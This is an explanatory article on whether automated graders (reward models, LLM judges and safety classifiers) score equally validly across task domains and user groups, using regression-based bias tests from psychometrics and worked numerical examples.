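# Whether reward models and automated graders are equally valid across task domains and user populations

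## What would it mean for an automated grader to be equally valid for everyone?

An automated grader is a system that scores, ranks or labels text in place of a person. Testing companies ran essay-scoring engines on exam answers long before chatbots existed. Three other kinds are now common. A reward model gives a response a numerical score. Developers train it on human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers to the same question they prefer and adjusting the model to score that answer higher. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or pick the better of two. A safety classifier labels text as harmful or acceptable.

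Developers usually justify relying on a grader with a single figure, such as 90% agreement with people. That figure is an average over every sort of case in the sample, so it can be high even if the grader does badly on some sorts. Exam designers faced the same problem sixty years ago. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace the research on it to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which people asked whether admissions and hiring tests discriminated by race. They point out that test questions correspond to a model's input features and test scores to its output, and that much of the mathematics carries over.

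### What graders are for

One use of automated graders is in training, where a language model writes answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but for advice or fiction the developer needs a substitute for human opinion, traditionally a reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes how DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model and had the model under training grade answers itself, guided by rubrics (written lists of what a good answer needs), with only a small set of human annotations. Recent technical reports suggest that the makers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 also build rubric-like criteria into their pipelines, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), though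 developers often document the practice only in part. As a result, the distinction between a reward model and an LLM judge has become less clear. Developers who collect fewer human judgments also have fewer to compare with the grader's scores for each group.

People also use graders to rank models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages nine evaluations, at least four of which use language models to grade some or all of the work. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders behind three evaluations with a newer model, chosen for its agreement with human judgement. Most models moved by less than a point on the index, but one rose by 2.7. The same release also updated one of the benchmarks, so the new grader may not account for all of the change.

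The remaining use is filtering. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a safety classifier sent almost all biology questions, including harmless ones, to a less capable model. The company had deliberately made the classifier that broad because it worried more about helping with biological weapons than about inconveniencing biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a later update cut these diversions by about 85%. Until then, a nurse asking about lab results would usually get an answer from a less capable model than a programmer asking about a bug. Anthropic knew about this inequality and chose it, which is one reason to treat whether error is unequal and whether that inequality is wrong as separate questions.

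### Valid for what?

Test specialists treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted for a stated use. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint rulebook of three American professional associations, define it as how well theory and evidence back a particular reading of the scores for a particular use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, calls this definition a consensus after a century of disagreement. A grader's validity therefore can't be judged until someone specifies what its scores should show and what will be done on the basis of them. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) extends the *Standards*' guidelines to generative AI that marks written answers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly recommends that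 regulators permit reliance on a system within the scope that the evidence supports, and that they not infer validity from predictive performance alone.

Whether a grader is valid depends on what its results are used for, as the programming benchmark SWE-bench shows. SWE-bench uses software tests to judge whether a model has fixed a reported bug. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the test results with the decisions of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. In a small check, a good fix failed the tests for only 1 of 27 issues. But the maintainers would not have accepted many of the fixes that passed. A pass may therefore be good evidence that the code does what the tests check, even if it is poor evidence that maintainers would accept it.

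The maintainer's decision is the criterion in this comparison, meaning the outcome that the grader has to predict. Elsewhere the criterion might be a teacher's mark or a user's choice between two answers. Most criteria are human verdicts, and *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) justifies using them without assuming that people are right. It argues that human codings are useful to the extent that they apply a stated standard in a way others can audit. People also disagree with one another, and a criterion can be biased against a group. A grader that agrees perfectly with a prejudiced examiner will pass any check that treats the examiner's marks as correct.

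Consistency alone doesn't make a grader valid. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly consistent. They asked seven LLM judges to check scientific claims for overstatement, then edited the claims. The judges kept their verdict about 94% of the time when an edit left the correct verdict unchanged, but changed it only 32% of the time when an edit changed the correct verdict.

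A flaw in a grader can be harmless in one use and serious in another. Suppose a grader marks every Swahili answer one point too low. DeepSeek's training algorithm samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each relative to the others, so if all of them are in Swahili, the missing point cancels out. If some are in English, it doesn't, and training will push the model away from Swahili. The error also doesn't affect a ranking in which every model answers the same Swahili questions. But if there is a fixed pass mark, some Swahili answers will fail that would have passed in English.

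### One figure, two subgroups

A subgroup is any set of cases on which a grader might be more or less valid than on the rest. Suppose a grader scores cases from one large subgroup and one small one, and a developer tests it on 1,000 cases.

| Subgroup | Share of cases | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80% | 95% | 760 | 40 |
| Small | 20% | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| Pooled | 100% | 90% | 900 | 100 |

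The small subgroup accounts for a fifth of the cases and three-fifths of the mistakes. A grader with 90% accuracy in both subgroups would have the same pooled accuracy. The pooled figure also depends on each subgroup's share of the sample, even when accuracy within each subgroup stays the same. It would be 82.5% with equal shares and nearly 94% if the small subgroup made up only 5% of the sample.

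Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the grader and the criterion give the same label. It is misleadingly high when one label is rare. If 5% of texts are harmful, a classifier that labels everything acceptable is right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the grader and the criterion each use each label. The classifier that labels everything acceptable has a kappa of zero. But kappa can mislead when comparing subgroups, because it also depends on how common each label is. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of harmful texts and 90% of acceptable ones in every subgroup, its kappa is 0.80 where half the texts are harmful and 0.43 where 5% are.

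For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the grader's scores rise and fall with the criterion, but not how strict the grader is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ran twelve LLM judges on student essays. Their correlations with human marks all lay between .47 and .56, but on the essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the gap between the strictest judge and the most lenient was 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

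Correlation also becomes unreliable when scores barely vary. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models' marks for mathematics answers correlated with human marks at 0.00 and −0.04, against about 0.48 for programming. A more likely explanation than total incompetence at mathematics is that both models gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks, which left almost no variation to correlate with the human marks.

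Surface features alone can also produce some agreement. Chen and colleagues built predictors that read only such features, for example a text's length, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets used to validate graders. Guessing would reproduce about half of the pairwise labels.

### Subgroups of what?

In an exam, the person who writes the answers also receives the score, so it is clear whom a bias would hurt. This is less clear with automated graders, because "subgroup" can refer to tasks (mathematics problems, essays), texts (answers in Bengali, comments that mention Muslims), the people who wrote the texts, or the people whose preferences the grader has to predict.

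A grader's error rate on a type of text can differ from its error rate for the people associated with that text. Many speakers of a dialect write standard English most of the time, so a grader's errors on dialect text don't translate directly into errors on those speakers' work. A comment that mentions Muslims may come from a Muslim or from somebody abusing Muslims. Reward models mostly score text that another model wrote. In those cases, there is no writer to treat unfairly, and the people affected are the users who will read the answers.

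Comparing a grader across tasks can require a common scale of quality. One can check whether a grader agrees with experts as often on proofs as on poems without such a scale, but some of the comparisons below depend on what it would mean for a proof and a poem to be equally good, which is much less clear.

When a grader predicts preferences, the correct score for the same text can differ between groups of users. If older users prefer the longer of two answers and younger users prefer the shorter, a reward model that gives each answer a single score must misrank the two answers for at least one group, however well it is built.

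### Four claims that people confuse

People who say that a grader is biased may mean any of these:

1. Average scores differ between subgroups. Example: essays from one school average 4 out of 6 and essays from another average 3.
2. Agreement with the criterion differs. Example: the grader matches teachers' verdicts on 95% of English answers and 70% of Hindi ones. Where the measure of agreement is a correlation, the technical term is differential validity.
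3. The same score means different things. Example: among answers that the grader scored 3, teachers gave the English ones 3 on average and the Hindi ones 4. This is differential prediction.
4. Equal quality gets unequal scores. Example: two essays argue a point equally well, and the one with non-native phrasing gets the lower mark. This is a failure of measurement invariance, the condition that cases of equal true quality have the same distribution of scores in every subgroup.

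A gap in averages is the easiest of these to observe and the weakest evidence of bias, since the essays from one school may be better. When critics asked the University of California to drop admissions tests because scores differed by race and income, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), one of the bodies behind the *Standards*, replied that this was "like blaming a thermometer for global warming". NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) cites the *Standards* for the rule that group gaps should prompt closer scrutiny but do not in themselves show bias. That rule is sound, but the thermometer comparison goes further because it assumes the test has already been checked for bias.

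Equal average scores don't show that a grader is equally valid for two groups. If one group's essays are a point better and the grader marks each of them a point too low, the averages will still match. A grader's errors can also cancel out across answers. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared three language models with university instructors on software topics. Google's Gemini marked only 0.06 points above the instructors on average, but its marks typically differed from theirs by 1.22 points. DeepSeek's model marked answers about software architecture 1.16 points too low and answers about Spring Boot, a programming framework, 0.32 points too high. The same mark from DeepSeek's model therefore tends to correspond to a higher instructor's mark on architecture than on Spring Boot.

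High agreement doesn't guarantee that a score keeps its meaning, either. If a grader matches teachers' marks exactly in English but always scores Hindi answers one point lower than teachers do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs within each language. Yet a 3 in Hindi means the same as a 4 in English.

Whether equal quality gets equal scores depends on what counts as quality. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, one of the models consistently gave essays with informal language or non-native phrasing lower marks than the human standard did. That looks like bias in a history exam, but phrasing is part of what an exam of formal English is meant to measure, so whether the lower marks were biased there would depend on whether the human marks had already taken phrasing into account.

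The last two claims on the list are equivalent for a grader that never errs. For a grader that does err, one can hold while the other fails if the groups differ in quality. Suppose 80% of one group's essays are good and 20% of another's, and a grader correctly labels 90% of good essays and 90% of bad ones in both groups. It treats essays of equal quality equally. But of the essays it labels good, 97% are actually good in the stronger group and only 69% in the weaker one, so the label deserves less trust there. To make the label equally trustworthy in both groups, a developer would have to hold the weaker group's essays to a stricter standard than the stronger group's essays of the same quality.

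The psychologist Richard Darlington put this conflict into a formula in 1971, as Hutchinson and Mitchell recount. Suppose the criterion has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with the score. For the same score to mean the same thing in both groups, the correlation between group and score must be 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. For equal quality to get equal scores, it must be 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The two requirements agree only if the score predicts the criterion perfectly or the groups don't differ on the criterion. Test designers who had to choose could check the first more easily, because comparing regression lines between groups takes only scores and a criterion, whereas nobody observes true quality directly.

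## How does the regression test for bias work?

A regression line is the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another. The test for bias uses the grader's score to predict the criterion, such as a teacher's mark, and checks whether the same line fits every subgroup. If the subgroups need different lines, a given score doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

### Cleary's studies of the SAT

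T. Anne Cleary developed the regression test in the 1960s at the Educational Testing Service, which produced the SAT, an American college admissions exam. She and a colleague had already looked for individual questions in the Preliminary SAT on which the gap between Black and white students was unusual compared with the other questions. They concluded that the questions weren't biased in this sense, and that any discrimination lay mostly in the exam as a whole.

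Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a subgroup if, when it predicts the criterion it was designed for, "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". Every test mispredicts some individuals, but under this definition a test is biased only if a formula fitted to everyone gives predictions that are, on average, too high or too low for the subgroup. She thought this might suggest unfairness, particularly when the predictions were too low.

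There was some reason to suspect that admissions tests were biased against Black students. Kenneth Clark and Lawrence Plotkin studied Black students who sought help to enter interracial colleges between 1952 and 1956, and reported that they did far better than their admissions scores indicated. But these students were a highly selected group, and their colleges differed widely in selectivity, so the same grade could represent different achievements. Cleary avoided the second problem by comparing Black and white students within the same college.

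Cleary's criterion was the student's average college grade. The predictors were the verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT and, where she could get it, the student's rank in their high school class. Finding Black students was hard because administrators overestimated how many they had and most colleges kept no record of race. At the first college, a state-supported institution in the east with about 5,000 male students, two people independently classified students by race from identification photographs, a third settled disagreements, and Cleary checked the result against a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. She then compared all the Black students with a random sample of white students and with another sample matched to the Black students on curriculum and year. She included the matched sample because a difference between the regression lines might come from the criterion,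 through the courses students took, rather than from the exam.

At the two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed, and the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. She concluded that the SAT was slightly biased in favour of Black students at that college, but cautioned that three colleges couldn't support a general conclusion. The samples also included so few Black students that the lines at the eastern colleges could have differed without the test detecting it.

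Researchers usually cite the journal version, Cleary's *Test Bias* (1968). Temp (1971), in a report also titled *Test Bias*, extended the comparison to 13 institutions and looked especially for the opposite error, in which a formula suited to white students underpredicts Black students' grades. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

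### The equation and its tests

The modern version of the test puts all the subgroups into one equation:

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG

Y is the criterion, X is the grader's score, and G is the subgroup, coded 0 for cases in the reference group and 1 for cases in the comparison group. For the reference group, the last two terms are zero, which leaves Y = b₀ + b₁X. For the comparison group, the equation becomes Y = (b₀ + b₂) + (b₁ + b₃)X. The two groups' lines therefore differ by b₂ in intercept and b₃ in slope.

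| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b₀ | Criterion value expected in the reference group at a score of zero |
| b₁ | Rise in the criterion per point of score in the reference group |
| b₂ | Gap between the two groups at a score of zero |
| b₃ | Difference between the groups in the rise per point of score |

If b₃ is zero, the lines are parallel and b₂ is the gap at every score, which is called an intercept difference. If b₃ isn't zero, the groups have a slope difference, and the gap depends on the score. With more than two groups, every group except the reference group gets its own G.

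In *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) set out the usual order of the tests. Each test compares a simpler equation with a fuller one and checks whether the fuller one explains significantly more of the variation in the criterion:

1. Overall test. Compare an equation that contains only the score with the complete equation. If the complete one is significantly better, the lines differ in some way.
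2. Slope test. Compare the complete equation with one that omits XG. If the complete one is better, the slopes differ.
3. Intercept test. Compare the equation with X and G to the one with X alone. If adding G helps, the groups differ by a constant amount.

If the slopes differ, an analyst may stop there, since a single constant can't describe the gap.

The share of variation that an equation explains is its R². To compare two equations, the analyst calculates

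F = [(R² of the fuller − R² of the simpler) / *q*] ÷ [(1 − R² of the fuller) / (*n* − *p* − 1)]

where *q* is the number of added terms, *n* the number of cases and *p* the number of predictors in the fuller equation. Suppose that in 400 cases the score alone explains 50.0% of the variation, the score and group together 52.0%, and the complete equation 52.1%. The overall test gives F = 8.7, well above the value of about 3.0 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The slope test gives 0.8, where it would need about 3.9. The intercept test gives 16.5. The data show an intercept difference and no sign of a slope difference. That isn't proof of equal slopes, because the slope test often misses real differences in samples of the usual size.

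The 1999 edition of the *Standards*, as quoted by Aguinis and colleagues, finds no bias if the groups' regression equations are "indistinguishable". This is stricter than Cleary's wording, under which there is bias only if the errors for a group consistently go one way. Under the *Standards*, any difference between the lines counts as bias, even if one group's errors are positive at low scores and negative at high ones.

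### An example with three groups

Suppose an automated grader and people mark the same answers on a 10-point scale. The answers come from three groups, and each group has its own regression line.

| Group | Line | Expected human mark at a score of 4 | Expected human mark at a score of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y = 1 + 0.9X | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| B | Y = 2 + 0.9X | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| C | Y = 3.5 + 0.5X | 5.5 | 7.5 |

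A developer who has human marks only for group A might use A's regression line for everyone. That would underpredict group B's marks by one point at every score. With A as the reference group, b₂ for B is 1 and b₃ is 0.

For group C, the error in predictions from A's line depends on the score. C's expected mark minus the prediction is 2.5 − 0.4X, which is zero at a score of 6.25. A's line underpredicts C's marks below that score (by 0.9 points at a score of 4) and overpredicts them above it (by 0.7 points at a score of 8). In group C, an extra point from the grader corresponds to only half a point from a person, so the grader's scores exaggerate the differences between C's answers.

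The consequences depend on where the developer sets the pass mark. To select answers with an expected human mark of at least 7, the developer would need a minimum score of 6.7 in group A, 5.6 in group B and 7 in group C. For an expected mark of 5, the minimums would be 4.4, 3.3 and 3. Group C's minimum is the highest of the three for a mark of 7 but the lowest for a mark of 5, so adding a fixed bonus to its scores couldn't correct them at both levels.

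A single line fitted to everyone still gives biased predictions. If the data contain only groups A and B, with the same spread of scores in each, and A supplies 80% of the cases, the common line is Y = 1.2 + 0.9X. It overpredicts A's marks by 0.2 points and underpredicts B's by 0.8. The error is larger for the smaller group because the larger group has more influence on the line.

Group C also shows why analysts shouldn't interpret b₂ by itself. Its value for C is 2.5, but that is the gap at a score of zero, which the grader may never give. If the analyst measures scores as distances from 6, b₂ becomes the gap at 6, which is 0.1. Neither number is the gap at 4 or 8. Plotting both lines over the range of scores that occur in the data shows the gap at each score.

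An average error of zero can hide a difference in slope. If half of C's answers score 4.25 and half score 8.25, A's line is 0.8 points too low for the first half and 0.8 too high for the second, so the errors average zero. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes methods for estimating a language model's quality from an LLM judge's scores, includes a check close to Cleary's definition. The check predicts the reference label from the judge's score, then tests on a small labelled sample whether the errors average zero for each model under evaluation. The paper warns that passing this check doesn't guarantee accurate predictions within subgroups or at extreme scores, and suggests checking errors separately in ten bands where that matters.

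A grader can be more useful in one group than in another even when both have the same regression line, because the line gives only the average criterion value at each score. Suppose two groups share the line Y = 1 + 0.9X, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 2. If human marks scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 3 in the second, the correlation between score and mark is 0.87 in the first and 0.51 in the second. The regression test would find no differential prediction, although the score predicts the mark for an individual answer much less accurately in the second group. This difference is called differential validity, and an evaluator has to check for it separately by comparing the correlations and the typical size of the errors.

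### Yes/no labels and pairwise choices

A straight line is a poor fit when the criterion has only two values, such as "harmful" and "acceptable", because it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression solves this by predicting the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

log-odds(Y = 1) = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG

The tests come in the same order, but they compare how probable each equation makes the observed labels, not how much variation it explains.

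The coefficients are harder to interpret because a constant gap in log-odds can mean a large difference in probability near the middle of the range and a very small one at the extremes. Suppose a safety classifier gives comments a harmfulness score X, and the log-odds that a human reviewer will call a comment harmful are −4 + 0.8X in one language and −3 + 0.8X in another. The slopes are equal, so the gap in log-odds is always 1. At a score of 5 the probabilities are 50% and 73%, while at a score of 9 they are 96% and 99%. It therefore helps to report the probabilities as well.

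For pairwise preferences, let D be the reward for the first answer minus the reward for the second. The equation is then

log-odds(first answer preferred) = b₀ + b₁D + b₂G + b₃DG

Here b₀ is the preference for whichever answer comes first when the rewards are equal, and b₂ is how much that preference differs between user groups. Both should be about zero if the analyst randomizes the order and users aren't swayed by it. The interesting coefficient is b₃, the difference between groups in how strongly a gap in reward predicts the choice.

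This equation can miss a difference in taste between groups. If older users prefer longer answers and younger users shorter ones, the reward gap might still predict both groups' choices equally well on average. To detect this, the analyst can add the answers' difference in length, L, and its product with G to the equation. If the coefficient on LG isn't zero, two answers with equal rewards but different lengths won't appeal equally to both groups.

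### Why reward models have no common zero

Most reward models trained on pairwise preferences use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer. Write r(x, y) for the reward given to answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp r(x, y₁) gives

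P = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))]

So only the difference between the rewards matters. Now add to every reward a quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The new difference is

[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The probability is the same for every f. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, so the preference data can't determine f. A trained model still ends up with some offset for each prompt, depending on things like its initial weights and how it generalises between prompts, but the comparisons don't make that offset reflect quality.

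Suppose a reward model gives two answers to an English prompt rewards of 2 and 1, and two answers to a Hindi prompt rewards of 5 and 4. The difference is 1 in both languages, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scored answer is 73% in both. The higher Hindi rewards don't affect which answer is picked for each prompt. But a developer who keeps only answers with a reward above 3 would keep both Hindi answers and neither English one. The average reward is also higher in Hindi (4.5) than in English (1.5), which doesn't show that the Hindi answers are better. The same problem affects comparisons of average rewards between academic disciplines, but not comparisons of two models on identical prompts.

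These offsets can produce an intercept difference in the regression test. Suppose human ratings in English equal the reward, and Hindi answers of the same quality get rewards 3 points higher. Regressing ratings on rewards would give b₂ = −3 for Hindi. This is genuine differential prediction, and it makes a shared threshold unsafe. The same offset disappears in the pairwise equation. An evaluator should therefore use ratings to test a reward model that applies a threshold, and pairwise choices to test one that only ranks answers to the same prompt.

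The result covers only offsets shared by all answers to the same prompt. A penalty on only one of the competing answers doesn't cancel, and neither do slope differences. Halving the rewards for every Hindi answer would leave the ranking unchanged, but it would reduce the predicted probability in the example from 73% to 62%, and so change how well the model predicts people's choices.

Differences between prompts can distort correlations too. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. About 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. When GPT-5 had to pick the best of four answers,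 it achieved 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, partly because it often gave several answers the same score. The overall correlation was higher because GPT-5's scores varied between prompts in much the same way as the reference scores did. GPT-5 scored each answer directly, but a Bradley-Terry reward model can add an arbitrary offset to all its scores for a prompt. Those offsets could lower the overall correlation and make a model that ranks answers well look poor.

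### What recent work regresses on what

Several recent works fit regression models to LLM graders, but many of them predict the grader's score, which shows what leads a grader to give high or low marks. Cleary's equation instead predicts the criterion from the score, and so shows what a score means in each group. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out the other regression line, from criterion to score, in 1971, and that Cleary had ignored it. When the grader is imperfect, the two lines can lead to different conclusions about bias from the same data.

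*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes using generalised linear models, a family that includes ordinary and logistic regression, to predict the mark an answer receives. The mark comes from either a person or an automated grader, and the predictors include who gave it, which language model wrote the answer and which question was being answered. Because marks from 1 to 10 may not be evenly spaced, the regression predicts a position on an underlying continuous scale, and estimated cutpoints divide that scale into marks.

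The framework can represent bias as an interaction. For example, to check whether graders favour their own model family, Dubois and colleagues add a term for each combination of grader and answering model. An analyst could do the same with languages to find out whether the gap between automated and human marks is larger in Hindi than in English. For pairwise choices, Dubois and colleagues use a logistic equation in which each grader has its own coefficient for the difference in length between the two answers. All their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but aren't evidence about how real graders behave.

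A difference in the average gap between human marks and grader scores isn't the same as differential prediction. If group C's average score is 7, its average human mark is also 7, so there is no average gap, even though a score of 4 still corresponds to a human mark of 5.5. Two groups can also have different average gaps when each score corresponds to the same human mark in both. If both groups follow A's line and their average scores are 4 and 8, the human marks are on average 0.6 points higher than the grader's in the first group and 0.2 points higher in the second.

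Other works also model the grader's output:

- *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses an equation with a complete set of group interactions to test whether an LLM weighs qualifications differently for, say, women and men. Its outcome is the LLM's score for a candidate, so it doesn't test whether that score predicts a recruiter's decision equally well for both.
- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compares nested equations, as Aguinis and colleagues do, but to explain a judge's preferences between answers. The simpler equation uses only perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, and the fuller one adds language. If the fuller one fits better, unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the judge's preference for some languages.
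- *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses Rasch models, which estimate the severity of each rater separately from the quality of what they rate. It tests for differential rater functioning, where a rater is stricter or more lenient with one group than its general severity predicts.

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?* (2025) is an intermediate case. Its regression predicts the scoring error on an essay, which involves the human mark. The predictors include the student's gender or first-language background and whether the model guessed it correctly. This can reveal larger errors for one group of students, but it can't show whether the same score means the same thing for each group, because the score isn't among the predictors.

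*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Cleary's test. Its method, Bridge, predicts the human rating from the judge's score and from features of the answer, such as length. Polo and colleagues applied it to six LLM judges on BigGen Bench, where human annotators rated answers against detailed rubrics, and on a sample of 5,000 Chatbot Arena queries. For all six judges and in both datasets, people rated longer answers higher than the judge's score alone would predict. In Cleary's terms, the judges underpredicted human ratings of long answers. This conflicts with the common view that LLM judges overrate long answers. Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to earlier work having compared whole systems instead of individual answers.

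Bridge has no term for the product of a feature and the judge's score, so it can detect whether a feature shifts the line up or down (an intercept difference) but not whether it changes the line's slope. It also estimates the slope less reliably than these shifts. When Polo and colleagues simulated a judge whose true behaviour was mildly curved, the average error in the slope rose from 0.01 to 0.27 (the true slope was 1), while the error in the feature effects hardly changed.

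Polo and colleagues split the Chatbot Arena queries into technical and non-technical ones and fitted the model to each group. They found no significant discrepancies between people and judges on technical queries and suggested that the problem lies mainly in subjective content. This is weak evidence of a difference between domains because, as they acknowledged, the split reduced their statistical power. On the non-technical queries, the effect of length also stopped being significant for three of the six judges after correction for multiple tests, even though the estimated effects for those judges were larger than in the full sample. Fitting one equation to all the queries, with a term for the product of domain and length, would have tested the difference directly.

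One of the two methods in Morandi's *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicts the reference rating from the judge's score, with a separate intercept and slope for each combination of judge and rubric. If the rubrics correspond to task domains, this is Cleary's comparison in another form. The method also pulls each rubric's line towards the average across rubrics, most strongly where there are few labelled examples. This makes estimates for small groups more stable, but it can understate how far their lines differ from the average. Morandi's experiment used a single rubric, an artificial judge and ratings from GPT-4 instead of humans, so it didn't test whether the lines differ between real subgroups.

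## When does the regression test give the wrong answer?

Two subgroups can need separate regression lines even when the grader treats them identically, or share one line even when it treats them differently, mainly because scores contain noise.

### How a fair grader fails the test

Suppose the criterion is exactly the true quality of each answer, T. The grader's score is X = T + E, where E is random error that averages zero, is unrelated to quality and has the same spread in both groups. Equally good answers then have the same distribution of scores in both groups, so the grader satisfies measurement invariance.

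Let r be the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from quality, and assume it is the same in both groups:

r = var(T) / var(X)

Within a group, the slope of the regression line is the covariance of criterion and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is unrelated to quality, that covariance is var(T), and the slope is r. A regression line always passes through the two means, and in a group with mean quality μ the mean score is also μ. The line is therefore

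Y = μ + r(X − μ) = (1 − r)μ + rX

Both groups have the same slope, but their intercepts differ by (1 − r) times the difference in their mean quality.

If r = 0.7 and mean quality is 6 in group A and 5 in group B, the regression lines are Y = 1.8 + 0.7X for A and Y = 1.5 + 0.7X for B, a gap of 0.3 points. An answer with a score of 6 then has an expected quality of 6.0 if it comes from group A and 5.7 if it comes from group B. The expected quality is lower in group B because 6 is a high score there but an average one in group A, and high scores are more likely than average ones to have been raised by random error.

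This artefact always makes the grader look lenient towards the weaker group, because a line fitted to everyone overpredicts that group's quality. Random error in the criterion doesn't cause it, since that error only scatters the points around the line. An LLM judge that gives the same answer the same score every time can still produce the artefact, because E includes errors that the judge would repeat.

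A larger sample makes a false alarm more likely. Aguinis and colleagues considered a hiring test with a reliability of 0.8, a gap of one standard deviation between the groups' average scores, and no true intercept difference. The significance test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. They calculated a rate of 11.7% with 250 people and 45.8% with 1,500, although the spurious effect accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in performance.

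### Why passing the test can require bias

To give groups A and B the same regression line, a developer would have to make the grader stricter with group B. If the grader subtracts c points from each of B's scores, B's intercept rises by 0.7c. The lines coincide when 0.7c = 0.3, so c is about 0.43. In this example, a grader that passes Cleary's test scores group B's answers 0.43 points lower than equally good answers from group A.

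The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved a general version of this conflict in 1997 for tests that measure a single underlying quality. If scores are noisy and the groups differ on average in that quality, measurement invariance and equal regression lines generally can't both hold. Both hold only when some other difference between the groups exactly offsets the effect of the noise.

An auditor can allow for this by comparing the observed gap with the gap that noise alone would produce. In the example, a fair grader would show a gap of 0.3, so an observed gap of 0.8 would leave 0.5 to explain. But this comparison requires an estimate of r, and the usual reliability statistics can give a very misleading one.

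Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, which estimates reliability from how consistently the checklist items rank the answers, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. An auditor who took 0.52 as r would expect even an error-free judge to show a gap of 0.48 points for each point of difference in quality. But an error-free judge would show no such gap if the criterion is the number of items an answer really satisfies.

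Labelled data give a better estimate. In the simple model above, r is the square of the correlation between score and quality. Zhu's judge had a correlation of 0.921 with the correct totals, so r is 0.85 and the expected gap is about 0.15 per point. This is still approximate because the judge's errors weren't random. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so it overrated poor answers more than good ones. A weaker group would gain more from such errors even if the judge treated all groups' answers the same way.

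### Differences in spread and selected samples

The derivation assumed equal reliability across groups. Aguinis and Culpepper derived the slope without that assumption in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (2023). If the criterion rises by β for each point of true quality, and no other influence on the criterion is related to quality, the observed slope in a group is β times that group's reliability. Groups with different reliabilities therefore have different observed slopes even when β is the same.

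Reliability can differ between groups even when the grader is equally accurate in both. Suppose the grader's errors have a variance of 1 in both groups, but quality has a variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. Reliability is then 4/5 = 0.8 in the first group and 1/2 = 0.5 in the second. An extra point from the grader corresponds to less extra quality in the second group, so this is genuine differential prediction. It arises because the second group's answers are more alike in quality, so retraining the grader to be more sensitive to that group would not address the cause.

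The effect can be large. When Zhu simulated a judge that always made errors on 4.72% of checklist items and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparisons between task domains are especially prone to this problem, since answers to easy arithmetic questions may be almost uniformly good while answers to essay questions vary more.

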